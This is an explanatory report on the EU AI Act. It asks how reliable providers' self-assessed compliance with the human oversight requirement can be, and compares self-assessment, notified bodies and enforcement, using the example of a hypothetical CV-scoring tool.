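# How reliable is self-assessed compliance with human oversight requirements for AI systems?

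## What the law requires and how a provider declares compliance

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It bans a few uses, regulates most others lightly, and places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, and systems that act as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems must allow human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop the system while it is in use. The provider must design the system to make this possible. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

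For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the provider checks the design before sale. The provider carries out the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements), signs a declaration of conformity, and affixes the CE marking. How much can an employer, a rejected job applicant or a regulator infer about human oversight from that declaration?

The reliability of a declaration is the probability that a system declared compliant is compliant. If providers had declared 100 systems compliant and 80 of them met the oversight requirement, reliability would be 80%. This figure depends on the quality of the systems being checked as well as the quality of the check. If nearly every system on the market were sound, even a check that passes every system would produce reliable declarations. A fairly careful check might still produce unreliable declarations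 if the market were full of poor systems.

Nobody can compute the figure for the AI Act yet, because the duties that would produce the declarations do not apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. According to the recitals, this was because technical standards and national authorities were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, accordingly puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

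The postponement covers the rules on which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers (organisations that use the systems in their work). The articles on conformity assessment, the declaration, the CE marking and registration kept the general date of 2 August 2026. The procedure for declaring compliance has therefore formally applied since August, although the requirements a provider would declare compliance with do not yet apply.

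Even after December 2027, declarations will accumulate slowly. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market by the starting date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A provider that makes its first sale in November 2027 may therefore never have to sign a declaration if it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The first declarations will cover new and redesigned systems, which may not be typical of those in use.

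### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the oversight requirement, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended text of the Act. Suppose a small software firm in Lyon sells employers a tool that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and shows recruiters a ranked list. The tool is a high-risk system because Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

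Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The standard depends on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define. Article 15 requires the provider to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 14 has no equivalent requirement for oversight. The firm in Lyon therefore does not have to publish, for example, the share of bad scores that recruiters notice.

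Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, if the instructions require recruiters to read every CV, but a busy recruiter will predictably reject everyone scoring below 50 without reading theirs, the firm must still take that behaviour into account.

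Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider may use one or both of two types of measure. It can build the first type into the system where that is technically feasible, for instance as an override button or a display of the reasons behind each score. It can identify the second type and leave the deployer to carry it out. For example, the Lyon firm might write in its instructions that a trained recruiter should review a sample of rejected applicants every week.

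The second option limits what anyone can infer from a declaration. The provider's declaration covers only Articles 8 to 15, while the employer's duty to carry out the weekly review falls under Article 26. That article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but otherwise leaves them free to organise their own resources. A declaration can therefore be true even if nobody at a given employer is overseeing the tool.

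Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable the overseers to do. For the CV tool they come out roughly like this:

- **Understand and monitor (a).** Recruiters need to grasp what the tool can and cannot do, well enough to spot anomalies. If it scores people with career breaks badly, they should be in a position to find out.
- **Stay aware of automation bias (b),** the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations for decisions, which is exactly what a ranked list does.
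- **Interpret the output (c).** Does a score of 72 mean a 72% chance of doing well in the job, or a resemblance to people the employer hired before?
- **Disregard or reverse it (d).** A recruiter must be able to invite the applicant in 140th place, or not use the tool at all for a particular vacancy.
- **Intervene or stop (e),** through a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

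An inspector could verify the last two abilities by trying the system's controls. The first three depend on what the person overseeing the system understands and notices, which varies from one employer to the next. Point (b) also requires only awareness of the bias, and a person can be fully aware of a bias and still give in to it. The better reading seems to be that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 fills this gap, since a system whose overseers notice nothing is not under effective oversight, however well they understand the theory. But all five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and under self-assessment the provider makes the first judgement of what is appropriate.

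Paragraph 5 sets a much more concrete requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The measures must ensure that the deployer does not act or decide on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where many such systems would probably operate. Article 12(3) requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results, so an authority can check afterwards whether two people were involved. Article 12 sets no such minimum for the CV tool's logs. They must record events relevant to risk and monitoring, but nothing in the article expressly requires them to show whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it.

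### The file, and the provider's check of it

The Lyon firm needs the technical documentation described in Article 11 and Annex IV before it can assess anything. On oversight, Annex IV requires this documentation to include an assessment of the measures needed under Article 14, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. It must also include information on how people can monitor and control the system, and a copy of the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The firm must also document its testing procedures and metrics and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

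Annex IV does not explicitly require the firm to test its oversight measures on actual recruiters. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer. It requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. On a strict reading, the firm should have decided beforehand what proportion of deliberately wrong scores recruiters must catch, and then measured how many they caught. On a looser reading, the thresholds concern the software's performance, and a reasoned description of the interface is enough for oversight. The wording allows both readings, so a provider that prefers the less demanding one can defend it.

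Annex VI sets out the self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, it has three steps and fills less than a page.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures by which it runs its development work, complies with Article 17. The system covers thirteen areas, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, and a framework assigning responsibilities to managers and staff. For the Lyon firm, the system might be a folder of procedures and a table of who signs off what.

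Next, the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system complies with the requirements, including Article 14. Someone at the firm, perhaps the product manager, reads the chapter on oversight, which describes the override button, the three reasons displayed under each score, and the instruction to review a weekly sample of rejections. That person compares these measures with the five abilities and decides whether the measures are enough.

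Finally, the provider verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. If the documentation describes three reasons under each score, the team should have built the released version to show them, and the monitoring plan should fit that version.

In the second step, the provider examines a file that it wrote itself. Annex VI has no testing step, so any testing has to come earlier, under Article 9. Annex VI also does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, or to write a separate report explaining how they reached their conclusion. The check can still be useful, because a conscientious product manager may know far more about the tool's weaknesses than an outside assessor could learn in a week. But the procedure would look the same on paper whether that manager spent a month or twenty minutes on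 the oversight chapter.

Small firms get some relief on paperwork, but they must meet the same oversight requirement as everyone else. They can supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, an option that the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger companies. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises can also comply with parts of the quality management system in a simplified way.

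### The declaration, the CE marking and the register

If the system passes the assessment, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must include the name and type of the system, the provider's name and address, statements that the provider issues the declaration on its sole responsibility and that the system conforms to the Act, references to any harmonised standards or common specifications used, the place and date of issue, and the signatory's name and signature. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also state that the system complies with data protection law. If an outside assessor took part, the declaration must include the assessor's name and certificate.

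That list does not include human oversight, which is covered, along with other requirements, by a single sentence stating general conformity. A reader of the declaration cannot tell what the oversight measures are or how anyone judged them. Under Article 47(4), the provider still assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, and it must keep the document up to date.

The provider then adds the CE marking, which is digital for software. Users must be able to reach it easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. When an outside assessor is responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The CV tool's marking will have no number, so an employer who knows the rule can infer that the firm did its own assessment.

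The firm then registers itself and the tool in an EU database before the first sale. The entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a basic description of the data it uses and how it operates, the countries where it is available, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. Most of the database is open to the public. Systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, including biometric ones, go into a closed section, where the entry omits the declaration and the instructions. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

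The provider must keep its assessment of the oversight measures for ten years and hand it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Without such a request, nobody outside the firm has to read it. A rejected applicant can look up the declaration and the instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures, and the employer receives the same instructions. Importers and distributors have to check only that documents exist: an importer, where there is one, must verify that the provider carried out the assessment and drew up the documentation, and a distributor must verify that the marking, declaration and instructions are there.

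The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the Lyon firm replaces its scoring model, it again has to decide for itself whether the three reasons under each score still help recruiters interpret the result.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

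Article 43 determines whether a provider can assess its own compliance or needs a third-party assessment, usually by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Whether enough notified bodies will be available is disputed. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. If harmonised standards are not produced, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

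| Type of system | Route under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | Self-assessment, with or without harmonised standards |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body |
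| Biometrics, where no such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not applied them or has applied them only in part | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as aircraft, cars and, since 2026, machinery | The product's own law; Article 14 does not apply directly |

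The first row contains most of the uses that people worry about, including the CV tool. For these uses, Article 43(2) requires providers to follow internal control, whether or not a harmonised standard on oversight exists by December 2027. Without a standard, the Lyon firm loses the presumption of compliance and has to describe its own solutions in the file, but it can still sign the declaration by itself. A provider of a biometric system would have to go to a notified body if there were no standard. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products already on the market) takes the notified body's place.

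Annex VII sets out the assessment by an outside assessor, the notified body, and is much more demanding than the self-assessment in Annex VI. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. It then either issues a certificate, valid for at most four years for Annex III systems, or refuses with detailed reasons, and it carries out periodic audits. The assessment still starts from the provider's file, as self-assessment does, and nothing in Annex VII expressly requires the assessor to watch a person using the system.

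The European Union's 2026 amendments rewrote the part of Article 43 that covers regulated products. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the law on the product requires a third-party assessment. Even so, some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. The amended text confirms that manufacturers can still do this when the product contains AI, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the amendments, a system that falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III follows the product law. For example, software for triaging emergency patients would have an outside assessor if it is also a medical device that needs a notified body, whereas under Annex III alone the provider would assess it.

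The amendments moved machinery out of this scheme and into Section B, so the oversight requirement will apply to AI in machines through new rules that the Commission must add to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the products remaining in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It can limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas, including Article 14.

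The division between the first row and the others may not be permanent. Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to bring the systems in points 2 to 8 under notified bodies, fully or in part. The Commission must consider how effectively internal control has prevented or minimised risks, and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The legislators thus treated the reliability of self-assessment as an open question that experience might settle.

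### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

The steps described so far follow only if the provider accepts that its system is high-risk, which it first assesses for itself. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that the system performs a narrow procedural task; improves the result of something a person has already done; detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review; or does preparatory work for an assessment.

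A claim of human review can support the conclusion that a system is not high-risk. The third condition explicitly mentions such review. More generally, if a person makes the real decision, the provider can argue that the system does not materially influence the outcome. Once the provider has concluded that the system is not high-risk, Article 14 no longer applies to it. A provider can therefore cite human oversight to avoid the requirement to make that oversight effective, without first showing that the reviewer ever disagrees with the machine.

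The Act limits this by always treating a system that profiles people as high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants almost certainly does that, so the Lyon firm cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a recruiter makes the final decision. Suppose the firm also sells a cheaper version that only extracts degrees, job titles and dates from CVs and puts them in a table. That looks like a narrow procedural or preparatory task. If a later update sorts the table with the "best matches" at the top, the tool has probably become high-risk, and the firm is responsible for noticing.

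The European Commission has tried to leave less room for argument about which systems are high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and consulted on them until 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The lawyer Barbara Angene's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026), says that under the draft a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even when a human makes the final one. That would rule out the simplest version of the human-review argument. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national authorities to follow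 the Commission's interpretation.

A provider that relies on this exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system. The original Act required the register entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the conclusion. The European Union deleted this useful item in the 2026 amendments to cut compliance costs, and the entry now names only the condition on which the provider relies. For the cheaper CV tool, an outsider would see "preparatory task" or similar wording, but not the provider's reasoning.

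These systems never receive a declaration of conformity under the Act, so any compliance rate for declared systems excludes them. If the providers with the weakest oversight were also the most likely to conclude that their systems are not high-risk, the remaining declarations would look more reliable, but the people affected by the undeclared systems would be no better protected.

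## The case for letting providers assess themselves

The official case for self-assessment is modest. The European Commission's *Recital 125* page reproduces the legislators' reasoning from the Act's preamble. Because high-risk systems are complex and carry risks, the legislators consider it important to develop a procedure involving notified bodies. But they limit that procedure, "at least in an initial phase", for systems that are not related to products, because professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and the risks are different in nature. The provider should therefore generally assess such systems "under its own responsibility", with biometrics as the only exception.

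The legislators treat self-assessment as the sensible choice for now, presumably until certifiers know more about AI. They do not claim here that providers judge their own systems better than outsiders would.

### What the Commission compared in 2021

The reasoning goes back to the impact assessment behind the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The Commission preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, over four alternatives: a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, binding requirements for high-risk systems without the codes, and binding requirements for all AI.

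The Commission also had to decide whether to enforce the requirements through inspections after sale, assessment before sale, or both, and it chose both. In an earlier public consultation, 62% of respondents had supported that combination and 3% had wanted inspections after sale alone. Respondents were less united on who should do the assessing, with 28% supporting outside assessment of high-risk applications and 21% supporting self-assessment.

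The Commission considered requiring outside assessment for all high-risk AI systems or for none of them. It argued that full internal checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, could be "an effective and reasonable solution" because regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. AI in products that already needed an outside assessor would still need one, and most other high-risk systems would go through internal checks.

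The case for self-assessment depends heavily on "strong enforcement". The Commission had in mind authorities with adequate resources that would investigate systematically and on their own initiative, inspect systems on site or remotely, demand documents and source code, order withdrawals and impose fines. Yet it had also found that authorities often lacked the resources, expertise and tools to supervise AI.

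The Commission also conceded that independent notified bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal checks. Most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, are there mainly because they affect fundamental rights. For these systems, the Commission recommended internal checks because it considered them reasonable in the circumstances, though weaker in principle.

### Why the provider might be the right assessor

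The simplest argument is that providers know their own systems best. The firm in Lyon built the scoring model, chose the training data and reads its customers' complaints. If the model scores people with career breaks badly, the firm's engineers will probably find out before anyone else, and they can change the interface themselves. The Commission said more generally in 2021 that providers may be best placed to prevent some risks early in development, while users often cannot fully understand how a system works.

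This argument is weaker for human oversight than for accuracy. Whether a recruiter notices a bad score depends on that recruiter's workload, training and manager, and the provider may know little about any of them. It could find out by testing the tool with real recruiters, but so could an outside assessor. A provider that knows about a weakness may also leave it out of the file if recording it might delay a sale.

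The Commission's argument that certifiers lack experience is stronger. Someone who certifies lifts knows how to check whether a brake holds, but may not be able to judge whether a ranked list leads recruiters to overlook good applicants. A certificate from an assessor who doesn't know what to look for may only create false confidence. But a small software firm is unlikely to employ an expert on discrimination either, so inexperience is also a problem when providers assess themselves. The argument also weakens with time, because the oversight duties will start to apply more than six years after the Commission made it. And certifiers will learn little about hiring or credit systems if the providers of those systems never go to them.

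Another argument for self-assessment is that a provider who assesses alone has nobody else to blame for a fault and is also the one who can fix it. Manufacturers "bear full responsibility for product conformity", according to Orgalim's *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026), a position paper from the association of Europe's technology industries. A provider with an outside certificate might assume it has nothing more to do. This is a plausible account of how providers behave, but under the AI Act the provider declares compliance on its sole responsibility whether it assesses itself or uses an outside body.

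Software also changes much more often than lifts do. Suppose the Lyon firm replaces its scoring model in March and rebuilds the ranking page in June, and both changes are substantial modifications. Under self-assessment, the firm can repeat the check as part of its normal release process. With an outside assessor, it would have to submit the file, pay and wait each time, and it might put off a change that would have helped recruiters. This problem is limited because only unplanned changes require a new assessment, but a second opinion would probably be most useful for those changes.

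### Cost and queues

The Commission put numbers on the cost argument in 2021. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Item | The Commission's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| Provider's work on data, documentation and information for users | About €10,000 per system at most, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting what firms would do anyway |
| Human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year, paid by the deployer |
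| Notified body's review of the technical documentation | €3,000 to €7,500 per system |
| Notified body's audit of the quality management system | €1,000 to €2,000 per day, with a shorter audit every year |

At the top of the range, the outside review alone would more than double the Lyon firm's compliance costs. The burden would be greatest for small firms, relative to their size. €7,500 is 11% of the average annual value added of a company with fewer than ten employees, which the Commission put at €69,000. For the average large company, with value added of €71.6 million, it is about 0.01%. Notified bodies would have to consider the needs of small firms when setting their fees, but this would only partly reduce the difference.

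The cost argument applies mainly to small firms, because the cost looks more manageable across the whole economy. The Commission estimated that outside assessment of every AI system would cost €1 billion to €3 billion in 2025, and expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. On those figures, outside assessment of all high-risk systems would have cost at most about €450 million, or less than 1% of the Commission's upper estimate of AI investment, €65 billion.

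These estimates may well be too low, because they assume that a notified body needs only one to two and a half days to review a system's documentation. For comparison, the Commission cited about €25,000 for the conformity assessment of a laptop, and an average of €275,000 under the machinery directive. The provider's own costs are uncertain too. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission has since acknowledged that several of its original compliance estimates could be higher.

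The entry for human oversight has a larger gap. The Commission treated oversight overwhelmingly as an operating cost for the deployer. It set aside no separate sum for the provider to design the oversight measures or test them on people, which is partly why self-assessment looks cheap. If a proper trial with recruiters cost the Lyon firm €20,000, it would be about three times the Commission's adjusted estimate for all compliance work.

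Waiting for outside certification could hurt small firms as much as the fees do. If too few notified bodies are ready when a requirement takes effect, providers have to wait, and a firm with one product may have nothing to sell in the meantime. In its May 2026 statement *The European Product Act*, the association Orgalim asks legislators to check the capacity of assessment bodies when they set deadlines for laws that require outside certification.

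### What industry says about self-assessment in other products

Much of the support for self-assessment comes from experience with other products. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 is the EU's common template for laws on products such as toys, electronics and machinery. Under its Module A, or "internal production control", manufacturers assess their own products, much as providers do under Annex VI of the AI Act. The Commission's work programme groups the current review of the framework with reviews of the rules on standardisation and market surveillance, under the name "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

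Industry associations have defended Module A. Orgalim wants it to "remain the default conformity assessment procedure" and strongly objects to the view that it is an opt-out from outside assessment. Orgalim does accept that the right procedure for a product depends on the type and degree of risk. The German digital association Bitkom credits Module A with "enabling low-burden compliance" in *A New Legislative Framework for the Next Decade* (2025), and in *The Future of the New Legislative Framework* (2026) it welcomes the Commission's intention to keep a choice of procedures according to risk. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's European association, defends the New Legislative Framework more generally. Its *Targeted Adjustments for a Future-Ready EU Product Framework* (2024) calls the framework a cornerstone of EU product law and asks for only limited changes.

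These associations have an obvious interest, since their members would pay for outside assessment. They also praise the framework mostly for easier market access, simpler rules and low costs, none of which shows how often declarations are true. The European Parliament (2025) is a more neutral source, but it credits the framework with improving the "consistency and efficiency" of product legislation, which could be correct even if many declarations were false.

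Industry associations support enforcement, and Orgalim openly criticises how it works now. In *The European Product Act* (2026), a set of ten proposals from February, it admits that the EU's market surveillance system "is still not working as it should" and that many member states make fewer than 500 checks a year. It wants minimum criteria for checks, an EU-level surveillance authority, and legal action against member states that neglect their duties. ZVEI (2026), the German electrical and digital industry association, describes the market surveillance rules as a cornerstone of the whole framework. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, asks for product safety rules that authorities enforce consistently.

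The associations also have some interest in describing enforcement as weak, because manufacturers that follow the rules lose orders to those that ignore them. But the associations want Module A to remain the default, which makes the admission awkward for them and therefore more believable.

Orgalim complains that authorities concentrate on consumer goods and overlook products that businesses sell to each other, on the mistaken assumption that these are more likely to comply. The CV tool is one of these products, so it will be a low priority if the authorities responsible for AI have the same habit. Orgalim also opposes including technical documentation and test results in a planned digital file on each product, and wants authorities to obtain them only through a reasoned request. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for this, but it would leave customers and researchers unable to do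 the checks that the authorities don't do.

### The conditions on which the case depends

Self-assessment can produce reliable declarations if the requirements are clear, if providers test their systems honestly and competently, and if providers that fail to do so run a real risk of being caught. None of the arguments above shows that self-assessment is reliable in all circumstances.

A provider can verify that it meets a requirement only if it knows what would count as failing. In 2021 the Commission assumed that many of the relevant harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years. They were not, and in its 2026 amendments the European Union acknowledges that this and other delays have made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) identified the problem in the original proposal and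 called for lawmakers to turn its vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The Commission itself had rejected giving providers only general criteria for deciding whether a system is high-risk, because this would leave them with too much legal uncertainty. Much the same objection applies to asking them whether oversight is "effective". The evidence has to show whether anyone can turn that word into a test that providers can clearly pass or fail.

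**Honest and competent testing.** The provider has to look for faults it would rather not find, and know how to look. Mökander and colleagues also wanted stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks. Even a conscientious product manager may press the override button, see that it works, and conclude that recruiters will use it when they should. The best available evidence comes from independent tests of products that only their manufacturers had assessed. If most of those products pass, the industry associations have a good case for trusting manufacturers.

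Penalties deter poor oversight only if providers face a real chance of detection. If proper oversight measures would cost a provider €40,000, and a fine and the withdrawal of its product would cost €400,000, a provider that cares only about money will pay for the measures if it thinks the chance of detection is above 10%. If the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed €4 million to have the same effect. Reputation and professional pride may also encourage compliance, but the Commission did not rest its case on them. Whether authorities inspect often enough and can recognise poor oversight is an empirical question.

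Strength on one condition cannot fully make up for weakness on another. Frequent inspections may deter a provider that would otherwise cheat, but they will not deter one that believes its oversight works. Unclear requirements also weaken enforcement, because an inspector who finds that recruiters never override the CV tool still has to show that the law required the provider to do something about it.

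## The case for third-party assessment, and the dispute over notified bodies

People who want outside assessment start from the provider's incentives. Suppose the product manager in Lyon has to decide in October whether the CV tool's oversight measures are effective, and three customers are waiting for the tool. A trial might show that recruiters miss most of the bad scores, and the firm would then have to rebuild the ranking page and sell nothing until spring. Article 14 is vague enough that a manager under this pressure can honestly conclude that a trial isn't necessary.

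An outside assessor doesn't lose those three sales. It may also catch faults that the provider missed, though fewer if the two tend to miss the same ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for this. If each assessor misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 30%, two assessors whose misses are unrelated would both miss 9% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second assessor would catch nothing that the first missed.

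Ghanem and Al-Bander write mainly about AI agents that audit other AI agents, but the formula holds for any two assessors. An assessor who only reads the provider's file will probably miss many of the weaknesses the provider missed, because a weakness the provider never tested for won't be in the file. An assessor who runs new tests has a better chance of finding it.

### What the advocates asked for

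The earliest official demand for third-party assessment of high-risk AI before sale was *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), published two months after the Commission proposed the Act. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The body of the opinion calls for such assessment "generally", while the summary calls for it "always".

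They argued more from uncertainty than from conflicts of interest. They conceded that EU data protection law doesn't require outside assessment even for high-risk processing of personal data. But they wrote that the risks of AI "are yet to be fully understood" and that outside assessment would strengthen legal certainty and confidence. The Commission had started from much the same uncertainty but concluded that providers should assess themselves until certifiers knew more.

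The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the CE marking to depend on compliance with data protection law, confirmed by an outside audit. Under the final Act, a provider whose system processes personal data instead declares its own compliance. The Act also did not adopt the general demand for third-party assessment, since biometrics is the only use in Annex III that can require a notified body.

The consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC also favour outside assessment, as does Germany's TÜV Association. The association's members sell such assessments, so its support deserves the same caution as the industry associations' support for self-assessment. The data protection authorities wouldn't earn certification fees, but their 2021 opinion argued that they should become the Act's national supervisors.

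In January 2026 the data protection authorities responded to the Commission's proposal to amend the Act. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simpler implementation but warned that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They wanted to keep the original starting dates or, failing that, to make the delay as short as possible, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026). They also wanted providers to keep registering systems they had classified as not high-risk, as Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* reports. The legislators adopted the delay and kept the registration requirement, but reduced the information required in each entry. They also kept self-assessment for hiring, credit and similar uses.

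### How a company becomes a notified body

A testing company in Munich that wants to assess face recognition systems would normally begin with accreditation. Each member state has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that checks whether private assessors are competent and impartial. In Germany this is DAkkS. Four of its staff, writing in a personal capacity, describe the system in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026).

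The accreditation body needs a standard to check the company against. Neither the EU nor the member states have set one for assessments under Annex VII, but the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers organisations that certify products, services and processes. It recommends this standard because Annex VII combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the product's documentation. A standard only for auditors of management systems would not cover the examination of documentation. Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence, but it doesn't by itself make the company a notified body.

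To become a notified body, a company applies to its country's notifying authority. If satisfied, the authority designates the company and notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the company then receives an identification number and a place on a public list, which the Commission must keep up to date.

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union introduced three sets of codes to specify which ones: one for AI in regulated products, one for biometric systems, and one for the underlying technology. The Munich company would need a biometric code and probably a technology code. There is no code for hiring or credit scoring, because no provider of those systems has to use a notified body. Because the codes classify assessors by product and technology, a company could hold every code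 it needs without employing anyone who has studied how people use the output of an AI system.

Once the company was designated, Annex VII would let it demand more evidence on human oversight, such as a trial with the security staff who will verify the matches. It would also periodically audit the quality management system.

The return visits may matter most for oversight. The quality management system must provide for monitoring the product after sale, and Jacobs and colleagues stress that only repeated checks can show whether a provider follows its own procedures. If the provider records how often staff reject a match, the auditor can ask why the rate fell from 8% to 1% in a year, though the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to record it. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system once, as part of the assessment, with no equivalent of these visits.

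### Who chooses and who pays

Under Article 43(1), as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), a provider that uses Annex VII may normally choose any notified body, so it can compare prices, delivery times and reputations for strictness. Legal scholars have objected to this arrangement for years, including Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung in *The European Union's AI Act* (2024). As Jacobs and colleagues summarise the criticism, the Act entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

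This objection weakens the argument from conflict of interest, because a notified body wants repeat business and so has a conflict of its own. Suppose the Munich company charges €10,000 for each assessment and is known for requiring trials with real users. It may lose clients to a competitor that accepts a description of the interface. Outside assessment could then cost more than self-assessment and produce much the same file, with an independent organisation's number added beside the CE marking.

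There are decent replies to this objection. A notified body has much less at stake in any one product than the provider does, since refusing a certificate loses it a client, while the provider may lose its only product. Public authorities also supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation, so a lenient body risks losing it. But the record of this system for other products includes the scandal over certified French breast implants.

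It also helps to stop treating independence as all or nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it from 0 to 3, according to who controls the auditor. Most third-party audits of algorithms reach only grade 2. The assessments under the AI Act fit the scale roughly as follows:

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | Nearest case under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who built the system review it themselves | Self-assessment of the CV tool by its product manager |
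| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Self-assessment by a separate internal team, which the Act allows but doesn't require |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm pays | A notified body that a biometrics provider has chosen |
| 3 | Somebody other than the audited firm appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | The market surveillance authority, when it assesses biometric systems for the police |

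The last row is an approximation, because the authority might still charge for its work. But the table suggests that critics of notified bodies and critics of self-assessment could both support an assessor that the provider doesn't choose.

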